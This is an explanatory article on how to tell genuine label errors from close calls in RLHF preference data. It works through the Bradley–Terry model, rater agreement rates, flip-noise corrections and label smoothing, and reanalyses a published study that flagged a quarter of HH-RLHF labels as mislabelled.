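# Telling Label Errors from Close Calls in Preference Comparisons

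## What a preference comparison records, and why two raters may disagree

A preference comparison, or pair, consists of a prompt and two responses. A human rater picks the better response, and that recorded choice is called a label. AI developers collect thousands of labels and train language models on them, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree about the same pair, so anyone who trains on the data has to decide whether to remove a dissenting label as a mistake or keep it as information about how people judge the two responses.

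Suppose five raters compare two explanations of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old. Both are correct and of similar length. One describes sunlight bouncing off the air, and the other compares light to waves of different sizes. Three raters prefer the first. It would be odd to say the other two were wrong. Now suppose the question is at what temperature water boils at sea level, and the responses are 100 °C and 50 °C. If one rater in five picks 50 °C, that rater most likely misclicked or did not read the responses. Yet both kinds of dissent are recorded in the same form, as a prompt with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response.

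### How raters produce labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared videos rather than text. They watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds, and indicated which they preferred. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare. The average query took them three to five seconds. The researchers stored each answer as the two clips plus a record of the choice.

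Today, the forms used to compare language model responses often let raters say how much better one response is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants read a query with two responses side by side and chose among five answers, from "A much better" to "B much better". The researchers then threw out 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Such checks catch some careless answers before training, but they can't catch a single wrong click by an otherwise attentive rater.

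Disagreement is visible only if several people label the same pair and the dataset records their answers separately, which is rarer than one might expect. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. It also reports failed attempts to use two other well-known datasets, PRISM and HelpSteer2. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores, with no record of who gave which score.

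### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard statistical account of these choices starts from noisy impressions. Each response i has a reward r_i, a hidden number for its quality. When a rater reads the response, she forms an impression U_i = r_i + n_i, where n_i is a random disturbance, and she picks the response with the larger impression. She therefore picks A over B whenever n_B − n_A is smaller than r_A − r_B. Call that last difference the margin, Δ. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that arises as the limit for the largest of many random quantities), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the chance of choosing A is

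P(A over B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the set-up to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 assumed Gaussian noise and got a slightly different curve. Ernst Zermelo had worked out the Bradley–Terry formula for chess by 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The choice between Gumbel and Gaussian noise matters little here because the two fitted models are usually very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues note.

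A margin matters only relative to the size of the disturbances. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the reward difference by a noise scale β, so the same difference in quality affects the choice less when β is larger. With β set to 1, as in the formula above, each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by e, about 2.7. A close pair is one whose margin is near zero, like the two accounts of the blue sky.

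*Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), which uses the same derivation, allows the disturbance to be variation within one person (in perception or in thought) as well as differences between people. A choice probability of 73% may thus describe one rater who picks A 73% of the time, or a crowd in which 73% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The formula fits both cases, and much of the argument about rater disagreement is about which one produced the data.

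Training infers rewards from choices. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a reward. For each label, the developer computes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) and adjusts the network to reduce the total. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the loss on those 100 labels is smallest at a margin of about 1, and if 99 choose A, it is smallest at about 4.6. The share of minority labels therefore determines how large a margin the network should learn. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising this loss recovers the true choice probabilities, provided that those probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form. The rewards are determined only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding 10 to every reward for a prompt changes no margin.

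In RLHF, the developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces the reward with β · log(π/π₀), where π is the probability the model in training gives the response, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is now a setting of the method. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) writes out this substitution in full. Training on each label therefore directly raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, whatever the reason for the choice.

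### How often two careful raters agree

Take two raters who judge independently and have the same probability p of choosing A. They agree if both choose A, with probability p², or if both choose B, with probability (1 − p)². The expected agreement rate is therefore

p² + (1 − p)².

With p = σ(Δ), this gives:

| Margin Δ | Chance of choosing the better response | Chance that two raters agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
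| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The table assumes that raters never misclick or skip the reading. Agreement is still lower than most people would guess because either rater can make the less likely choice. At a margin of 1, each rater picks the better response almost three times out of four, yet the two disagree on 39% of such pairs. Developers have reported agreement rates of 63% and 73% for real preference data, both well within the table's range.

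### Four causes of a dissenting label

The error in the boiling-point example is probably a flip or a lapse. A flip is a recorded label that reverses the rater's actual judgement, as when she knew that the answer was 100 °C but hit the wrong button. A lapse is a random answer given without regard to the responses. Neither depends on how far apart the responses are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula alone, however, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Christiano and colleagues added a correction to the formula because, they reasoned, real people keep some constant probability of error even when the difference is extreme. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, also has a separate setting for accidents. The simulated rater makes a Bradley–Terry choice, which is then reversed with a fixed probability.

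The dissent about the blue sky looks more like chance variation on a close pair. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review decades of behavioural research in which people form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so the same person may answer differently next week. They accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference that is defensible to train on. But they object that random-utility models, the family that includes Bradley–Terry, do not distinguish this case from a rater who has no preference and answers because the form requires it, or from a systematic effect of wording or presentation order.

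In stable disagreement, raters differ from one another, but each would give the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They would treat this case differently from a clash of values, since better instructions might fix a misreading of the criterion, whereas a real difference in values may call for models that adapt to their users. A mixture model can represent either case. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each group of raters has its own rewards, and the overall choice probability is the weighted average over the groups. Suppose half the raters see a margin of +3 on some pair and the other half a margin of −3. Two raters drawn at random then agree 50% of the time, exactly as they would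 if everyone saw a margin of zero, but each would repeat their own answer about 91% of the time. To tell individual preference from inconsistent or accidental answers, *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) had every participant annotate the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios a second time.

A rater may also miss a real difference between the responses. Suppose two worked solutions to a compound-interest problem have the same layout, but one leaves out a year. A rater who doesn't redo the calculation sees a close pair and may well prefer the wrong solution for its friendlier tone. She clicked what she meant to click and, like everyone else, wants a correct answer, but she would judge the gap between the solutions differently if someone pointed out the missing year. Asking her again may not help, because she may overlook the error again, and if most raters overlook it, they will agree with one another and all be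 wrong. One remedy is to give raters the relevant fact in advance. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) saw the reference answer next to the two responses and were told to put correctness first.

The causes can combine. A hurried rater is more likely to misclick and to overlook a missing year, and a close pair leaves more room for personal taste.

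### Flips and coin tosses in the formula

Flips are easy to add to the model. Let ε be the flip rate, the share of labels that come out reversed whatever the margin. A label for A then arises in two ways: the rater judged A better and no flip occurred, with probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or she judged B better and a flip occurred, with probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). The sum is

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ),

which is the noise model that Chowdhury and colleagues use.

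Christiano and colleagues put their correction differently, assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random. If α is the share of random answers, the chance of a label for A is α/2 + (1 − α)σ(Δ). Setting α = 2ε turns this into the flip formula, so 10% random answers have the same effect as 5% flips, because half of the random answers match what the rater would have chosen anyway. The random-answer form is still in use, for instance in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), where the raters are language models. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues do not explain how they chose 10%, and fits the share to data instead.

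When the margin is zero, flips don't change the label probabilities, because each response already has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a 5% flip rate, the chance that a label favors the better response can't exceed 95%, and the chance that two raters agree can't exceed 90.5%, however large the margin. At a margin of 3, these flips lower expected agreement from 91% to 83%.

The formula also gives the probability that each of the two dissents at the start came from a flip. A minority label, meaning a label for the lower-reward response, results from a flip with probability εσ(Δ)/(1 − q). If we assume 5% flips in both pairs, a margin of 0.2 for the sky pair and a margin of 6 for the boiling-point pair, this probability is 6% for the sky pair and over 95% for the boiling-point pair. The calculation takes the margin and the flip rate as given, but both are unknown in real data.

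### What counts as an error

To call a label an error, one needs something that it should have matched. There are at least three candidates: the better response, the rater's own considered view, and the majority of raters. Keep the same margins and the same 5% flips, and suppose that three raters label each pair. The expected share of "errors" is then:

| The label should match | Sky pair (Δ = 0.2) | Boiling-point pair (Δ = 6) |
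| --- | --- | --- |
| The response with the higher reward | 46% | 5% |
| The majority of the three raters | 25% | 5% |
| The rater's own judgement | 5% | 5% |

The choice of reference hardly affects the count for the obvious pair, but it changes the count for the close pair by a factor of nine, even though nobody's behaviour changes.

Published work uses all of these references, often without comment. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) takes the better response as its standard and treats σ(βΔ) as the probability of a "correct label", so every minority label on a close pair counts as mislabelled. At a margin of 0.2, that would be 45% of the labels, even if none were flipped. Aouad and colleagues apply the same standard in their simulations, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model defines the true rewards. They call labels "noiseless" if the response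 with the higher reward always wins, and "noisy" if the labels come from the Bradley–Terry formula. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) reports "user error rates" of mostly 15% to 40% for its simulated raters, a figure that combines random choice under the Bradley–Terry model with accidental mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues count both "incorrect and ambiguous" pairs as noise. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a pair can have its own flip probability, with 0.5 representing inherent ambiguity, so a "flip" may just be a close call.

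A rater's considered view is perhaps the fairest standard for her labels, but it is hard to observe. The last row of the table instead uses her judgement at the moment of the click. By that standard the compound-interest label is correct, even though she would have judged it wrong once she knew about the missing year. Asking raters the same question again is one way to approximate their considered views. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. If they held a fixed view on every pair, at least one of the two answers in each of the other 24 comparisons departed from it, which is at least 24 of the 150 answers, or 16%. On close pairs, however, they may not have had a fixed view.

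Discussion is another approximation. The annotators of *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) agreed 63% of the time at first (unrelated to the 63% mentioned earlier) and about 85% of the time after discussing their differences. Some of that gain presumably came from people noticing what they had missed, and some from people giving in. The researchers discarded the items that stayed contested, reasoning that each response might have its own advantages and neither be the clear winner.

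The majority label is the easiest reference to obtain, since it requires only the labels themselves, but it depends on who votes. *Whose Gold?* computes separate majority labels for the crowdworkers and the experts in MultiPref and finds large disagreement between the two pools on individual items, so the same label can be an error by one pool's majority and correct by the other's.

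## The view that the model already expects disagreement on close pairs

If two explanations of why the sky is blue are about equally good, the Bradley–Terry model predicts roughly a three-to-two split among five raters, even if nobody misclicks. On this view, minority labels on close pairs correctly indicate that the pair is close, and the standard training loss already uses that information properly. A developer who adds a correction for "noisy labels" would be correcting for randomness that the Bradley–Terry model already includes, and the resulting reward model would greatly overstate how strongly raters prefer one response.

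*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that its comparisons "do not have unambiguous ground truth, especially for pairs of similar outputs". The design made such pairs common, since both responses came from the same model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In that paper, the difference between two responses' rewards predicts how likely labellers are to prefer one to the other. A margin of 0.2 for the sky pair predicts that about 45 in 100 labellers will choose the slightly worse account, so the prediction is correct if they do.

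Chess ratings work the same way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early assistant built at Anthropic, equates one unit of margin with about 174 Elo points. Leaving draws aside, a player with that advantage wins 73% of games. The weaker player wins the rest, and nobody takes those wins as evidence that the result was recorded wrongly.

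### How opposed labels average out

Let Δ be the margin that the network currently assigns to a pair. A training step on a label for A raises Δ in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), and a step on a label for B lowers it in proportion to σ(Δ). If a share p of the labels favour A, the two pulls cancel when

p(1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − p)σ(Δ),

which happens exactly when σ(Δ) = p. For 100 labels on the sky pair, 55 labels pull upwards with a strength of 0.45 each and 45 pull downwards with a strength of 0.55 each. Both sides come to 24.75, so the margin stays at 0.2.

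Deleting the 45 dissenting labels as mistakes removes the only thing holding the margin down, so the remaining 55 push it up without limit. The network learns to treat one explanation as infinitely better than another that 45% of people preferred.

Milder cleaning causes the same kind of damage, but less of it. A filter that removes half of the minority labels doubles the odds on every pair, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to every margin. That hardly matters for the boiling-point pair, but it raises the sky pair's margin from 0.2 to 0.9, which turns a near toss-up into a 71% preference. Majority voting has a similar effect. If a developer collects three labels per pair and keeps only the majority's choice, a true choice probability of p becomes 3p² − 2p³, so 55% becomes 57% and 70% becomes 78%. The margin grows by about half in both cases.

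Bai and colleagues checked whether this averaging works in practice. They sorted held-out comparisons by the difference Δ between the two reward scores, then measured how often the crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored response. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, this frequency followed 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. So the opposed labels produced suitably small score differences without any special treatment. This is good evidence that the loss works as the theory predicts, but not that the labels were free of errors. A network trained on labels with some flips learns the probability of the recorded label, flips included, and can be just as well calibrated.

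### What 63% agreement implies if nobody makes a mistake

The 63% and 73% agreement rates in the previous section come from these same two developers. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which they called poor. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3).

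We can estimate how many minority labels such rates would imply without any flips, lapses or missed facts. Suppose the two raters of a pair have the same choice probability p and choose independently. Let m be the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the expected share of minority labels on that pair. The raters then disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). At 63% agreement they disagree on 37% of pairs, so m(1 − m) must average 0.185.

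If all pairs are alike, m(1 − m) = 0.185 for each pair, so m = 24.5%. Each rater then picks the better response 75.5% of the time, and every margin is about 1.1.

Suppose instead that the dataset mixes pairs on which everyone agrees with pairs that are exactly tied. Raters disagree on half of the ties and on nothing else, so 74% of the pairs must be ties to produce 37% disagreement. Labels on the ties split evenly between the two responses. An exact tie has no worse response, but if we treat one response as worse by a margin too small to notice, the labels favoring it are minority labels and make up 37% of all labels.

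Every other mix of pairs lies between these figures, because m rises faster and faster as m(1 − m) approaches its maximum of 0.25. Spreading the pairs out while keeping the average of m(1 − m) fixed can therefore only raise the average of m, and the mix of certain pairs and exact ties is the widest possible spread. In a more realistic case, the margins follow a bell curve around zero. A standard deviation of about 1.36 then gives 63% agreement. About 28% of labels are minority labels in this case, and more than half of all pairs have a margin smaller than 1.

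| Raters | Agreement rate | Minority labels if all pairs are alike | Minority labels if pairs are either certain or tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% | 37% |
| OpenAI's training labellers | 72.6% | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's held-out labellers | 77.3% | 13.1% | 22.7% |

So a quarter to a third of the labels in a dataset can favour the worse response even if every rater reads carefully and clicks what they mean. This also limits any reward model's score on a test set of single labels. At 63% agreement, a model that always prefers the better response would match between 63% and 75.5% of the labels.

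Two raters drawn at random from one pool don't need to share the same p, because the formula also holds with the pool's average choice probability. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish close calls from stable disagreement between raters. The formula also assumes that raters choose independently, which can fail. If both raters favor longer responses, they will agree more often than two independent judges of quality would.

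Anthropic's 63% fits the assumptions least well, because the researchers and the crowdworkers were two different pools. If the researchers had always picked the better response, the whole 37% of disagreement would come from crowdworkers picking the worse one. The minority share across both groups would then be 18.5%, which is below the range above. The figure also comes from only about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspected that these were a poor sample because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Given sampling error alone, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 68%, which would widen the range of minority labels to between 20% and 42%.

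The dataset left out ties and every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. This should have removed many of the close pairs, but the researchers still disagreed with the crowdworkers on more than a third of what was left. A rater can form a strong impression of a close pair by chance. But Bai and colleagues also report that crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, which looks much more like a missed fact than a close call. I wouldn't be surprised if the true error-free share is well below 100%, and the calculation doesn't rule that out.

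 It shows only that a low agreement rate is not, by itself, evidence of errors.

Agreement may fall as language models get better. When Bai and colleagues tested their reward model only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They offer three explanations: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for the effect of similar scores, because it predicts more disagreement when scores are closer. A developer's agreement rate may therefore drop from one year to the next because the pairs are closer, even if the raters are as careful as before.

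### Counting the same disagreement twice

Now suppose that a developer takes the minority labels for flips and corrects for them. The correction turns the earlier flip formula around, so that the share q of recorded labels for A gives back the choice probability:

σ(Δ) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If the raters flipped a share ε of the labels, this recovers the true choice probability p. But if they flipped none, q already equals p, and a developer who assumes ε = 0.2 gets a fitted probability of (p − 0.2)/0.6. The last column of the table shows the result of label smoothing, a different remedy discussed below.

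| True choice probability | True margin | Fitted probability after correcting for 20% flips | Fitted margin | Fitted probability with label smoothing at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.20 | 58% | 0.34 | 53% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 83% | 1.61 | 62% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 100% | infinite | 68% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 100% | infinite | 74% |

At 80% agreement, the correction attributes all of the disagreement to flipped labels and treats the preference as certain. At 90%, the formula would return 117%. No margin can produce a probability above 100%, so the network keeps increasing the margin for as long as training lasts.

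The problem gets worse if the developer estimates the flip rate from the disagreement itself. Suppose every pair has p = 0.755, so that raters agree 63% of the time and choose the worse response 24.5% of the time. The developer enters 0.245 as ε, and the fitted probability becomes (0.755 − 0.245)/(1 − 0.49) = 1. Every margin in the dataset is then infinite, even though the raters made no mistakes. The same happens for any p above one half, because setting ε = 1 − p makes the numerator and denominator both equal to 2p − 1. With bell-curve margins and ε = 0.28, the correction makes nearly half of the margins infinite.

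Some real flips don't rescue the procedure if the developer overestimates them. If raters flip 5% of labels and the developer corrects for 20%, every pair with a choice probability above 83% still becomes a certainty. Ignoring real flips is the gentler mistake. With 20% flips and no correction, a true 70% comes out as 62%, and the margin shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but it stays finite and keeps its sign. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate therefore has some reason to guess low. (Whether the labels themselves can reveal ε is a matter for a later section.)

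The size of the margins matters in reinforcement learning, where the developer usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because larger margins outweigh the penalty more easily. It also matters in DPO, where the margin directly sets how far the model moves. With β at 0.1, training to a margin of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 4,800, and training to the inflated margin of 1.61 multiplies them by almost 10 million. The size does not matter when a developer generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. For that use, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* correctly argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the rewards leads to the same best response.

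Label smoothing errs in the opposite direction. It trains on each label with weight 1 − ε and on the reversed label with weight ε, so it fits a probability of p as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At ε = 0.2, 70% becomes 62%. Real flips cause the same shrinkage, so smoothing a dataset that contains flips shrinks the margins a second time. The two remedies are easy to confuse. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write the loss of robust DPO in the smoothing form and describe ε as the flip rate. Using that formula to undo flips moves the probabilities towards 50% when they should move away from it.

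### Papers that call ordinary disagreement an error

Researchers could easily avoid the double count by using "error" only for actual errors, but many also use it for disagreement that the model already expects. In its experiments, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* draws labels from σ(βΔ), with six values of β from 0.5 to 10, and describes them as having "annotation error rates" of 5% to 38%. But the simulated raters never flip a label or stop paying attention. Changing β only rescales the margins, so a Bradley–Terry model can represent the result exactly. A reader who mistook the 38% for a flip rate and corrected for it would raise every choice probability of 62% or more to 100%.

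The wording also affects how we read the results. The paper compares the usual Bradley–Terry reward model with a classifier that scores each response separately. It finds that the classifier performs better at high "error rates", while Bradley–Terry performs better when fewer than 10% of labels are "wrong". This difference may well be real, but it shows how the two methods perform with small margins and a fixed supply of 40,000 labels, and we can't infer from it how they would perform with misclicks.

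Sun and colleagues call close pairs a source of "potential noise" in a paper that also cites the Bradley–Terry formula. Their example is a question about relieving stress at work. One response suggests outdoor sports at the weekend (reward 0.9) and the other suggests stretching during breaks (0.8). They call this pair ambiguous and contrast it with a clear pair, in which the worse response recommends getting drunk (0.1). Their method requires a larger margin for clear pairs than for ambiguous ones, and it raises benchmark scores by 4.4% on average. Those gains don't show whether human disagreement on close pairs is noise, because a reward model, not people, labelled the training data. The data also paired the best of five responses with the worst, which leaves out many close calls.

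The most direct comparison is in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, by Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025). Each label records which of two preferences is stronger, so the "margin" here is the difference between two margins. In one experiment they reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of these labels at random. In another they drew the labels from a Bradley–Terry model with that difference divided by a temperature between 1 and 16, which they called "structured label corruption". Random reversal lowered the trained models' win rate, but as the temperature rose, the win rate stayed between 54% and 59% and test accuracy rose slightly.

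With Bradley–Terry randomness at a temperature of 16, a pair one point apart gets the right label only 51.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If accuracy doesn't suffer even then, it probably depends little on the labels of such close pairs, so this doesn't show that the randomness is less harmful than flips. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the randomness mildly guards against overfitting, which is also possible.

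### Can a network average labels that it sees only once?

The argument so far relied on 100 labels for the sky pair. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, and for a single label the loss is lowest at an infinite margin. A flexible enough network could memorise every label, including those on close calls, and then the labels would not average out.

A network can only average labels across similar pairs. If it can't distinguish the sky pair from a thousand other pairs of decent explanations, it can only fit the typical split among them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* gives a precise result for networks of limited size that take response features as input. With enough comparisons, and if the true rewards vary smoothly with those features, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones, even though each response appears in only one comparison.

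Large networks can memorise their training data. OpenAI asked its labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When the researchers shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that processing all pairs from one prompt together solved this and greatly improved accuracy on held-out data. Bai and colleagues typically trained their reward models for only one pass. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, a second pass lowered the test accuracy of ordinary DPO from 71.2% to 68.4%.

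The objection is sound, but it calls for a different fix. In a single pass, the network sees each label only once, so the updates from opposed labels on similar pairs can still cancel. Training for fewer passes or collecting several labels per pair addresses the memorising. Correcting for flips doesn't, because the loss on a pair with one label is still lowest at an infinite margin. Label smoothing helps because it limits the margin of a memorised pair, to 1.39 at ε = 0.2. That is a decent reason to use it, though it also shrinks the margins that the network had right.

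Each label on a close pair also provides little information. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 400 labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* reports that reward models trained on pairs of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten were often uninformative. The average margin of these pairs was similar to that of randomly chosen pairs. A developer might sensibly spend the labelling budget on pairs with wider margins to learn more for the money, but that is no reason to treat the labels on close pairs as wrong.

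### What if the logistic curve is wrong?

Much of the argument does not depend on the Bradley–Terry curve. Any curve that passes smoothly through 50% at a margin of zero predicts frequent dissent on close pairs. The bounds on minority labels and the formula for the double count use only choice probabilities, so they hold for any curve. The logistic shape matters when we translate probabilities into margins.

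It also matters when several pairs share responses. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 60%. No set of rewards can reproduce this circle. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimizing the loss in such cases gives the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones on average, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the circle, the closest fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by ten percentage points each time.

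Flipping labels at a constant rate also bends the curve, but only slightly. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C with a probability of 70% each. Bradley–Terry then implies 84% for A over C. With 20% of labels flipped, the recorded shares become 62%, 62% and 71%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first two would predict 73% for the third, only two points above the recorded share. The fitted model accounts for most of the flips' effect with smaller margins, which makes the flips hard to detect.

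This view explains disagreement on close pairs, but not why one rater in five would say that water boils at 50 °C. A network trained on such labels without correction learns a margin of about 1.4, as if the right and wrong answers were moderately close in quality.

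## The view that much disagreement is mislabelling

Many researchers think that a large share of the dissenting labels in preference datasets are mistakes, and that developers should find and correct them before training. For example, if one rater in five says that water boils at 50 °C, a close call can't explain the disagreement.

There are good reasons to expect labelling mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise among the causes of wrong labels. Attentive raters also miss errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that preference scores under-represent factual accuracy, and that a response's assertiveness skews how many factual errors people notice in it. Few developers check for such mistakes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits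 of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no agreement statistics.

Rechecking labels does turn up mistakes. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reports a study in which annotators judged existing preference pairs afresh and wrote notes on them. The researchers then sorted the doubtful pairs by apparent cause. One group consisted of plain human mistakes, including pairs where the annotator left no note, usually because the mistake was obvious, though a blank note might also mean that the annotator had nothing to add. Other groups contained travel and book recommendations, pairs of greetings, and pairs on which raters seemed to apply different criteria, so the second look also found close calls and differences in taste.

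A network fits wrong labels along with right ones. Pan and colleagues show that if an item's label is wrong with probability ρ, the item's expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true preference plus ρ times the loss against the wrong one. With ρ at 0.2, a fifth of the training signal on the boiling-point pair favours 50 °C. But the formula assumes each item has a single true preference, so every minority label counts as noise.

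### Ten reward models and a quarter of the labels

The best-known evidence for widespread mislabelling comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (January 2024). Wang, Zheng and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic. They set aside a tenth for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest. All ten were based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and received the same labels, each in a different order.

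For each pair, the researchers subtracted the reward of the rejected response from the reward of the chosen one and averaged the result over the ten models. They call this average the preference strength. It is positive when the chosen response has the higher average reward, which matches the recorded label, and negative when the rejected response does. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though the models had trained on those labels.

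In one example from *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the analysis, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The rater chose the response "That's a tough one." over a full paragraph of sensible advice, and the pair had a strength of −5.86. Another user wanted help with a running routine, and both responses only asked what kind of running or programme the user had in mind. That pair had a strength of 0.0027. In a pair with a strength of 9.16, the rater preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address over a response that supplied one.

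To check the scores, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which they sorted by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of those in the highest group.

They also divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set. The next two tenths produced models that were right about half the time, and the remaining six produced useful ones. When the researchers reversed every label in the two lowest tenths, the models trained on them improved markedly. They concluded that the lowest 20% of the data is mostly mislabelled and the next 20% is ambiguous.

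Finally, they used the corrected reward models for reinforcement learning, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training was steadier than with the uncorrected reward model. They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers to 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary requests for help. Its judgments showed a clear improvement on the harmful requests and a smaller one on the ordinary requests.

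### The same results without any errors

The argument is weakest in how the researchers selected the suspicious labels. A label has negative strength when it favours the response with the lower estimated reward. If the models have learned the rewards correctly, such a label is by definition a minority label, which raters produce even when they make no mistakes.

We can work out what the analysis would have found in a dataset with no label errors. We assume that the margins follow the bell curve from the previous section, which gives 63% agreement between careful raters. We also assume that the reward models have learned every margin exactly and that GPT-4 behaves like one more rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The lowest and highest groups of 500 each make up about 3% of the validation set.

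| Measurement | Wang and colleagues | Expected without errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels with a negative strength | 25% | 28% |
| GPT-4 agreement, lowest group | 16% | 13% |
| GPT-4 agreement, group near zero | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-4 agreement, highest group | 96% | 97% |

The close match is partly luck, because real reward models only estimate the margins and the bell curve is only a guess. Still, an error-free dataset could easily have produced all four numbers.

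The low agreement in the bottom group can arise without errors, because the group collects the less likely outcomes of a random process, and repeating the process will mostly produce the likelier outcome. If raters compare 1,000 pairs with a margin of 1.6, the formula predicts that they will choose the worse response in about 170 of them. A second careful rater who sees those 170 pairs also has a 17% chance of choosing the worse response each time, so she will disagree with about 83% of the recorded labels.

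The training experiments have the same problem. In an error-free dataset, the lowest tenth would consist entirely of minority labels. A network trained only on these labels learns to prefer the worse response and scores below 50%. Flipping them makes each one favour the better response, so accuracy rises whether or not anyone made a mistake. Accuracy also depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so it wouldn't reveal that the flipping had inflated the margins, as happens when a developer corrects for disagreement that the model already expects.

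One result counts against the idea that the flipped labels were mostly random mistakes. Reward models trained without flipping or softening any labels did better than the corrected ones on the original validation set, which people had labelled. The uncorrected models' accuracy peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then declined. Wang and colleagues attributed these models' better performance to overfitting to noise, and gave more weight to the pairs labelled by GPT-4, on which the corrected models performed more steadily.

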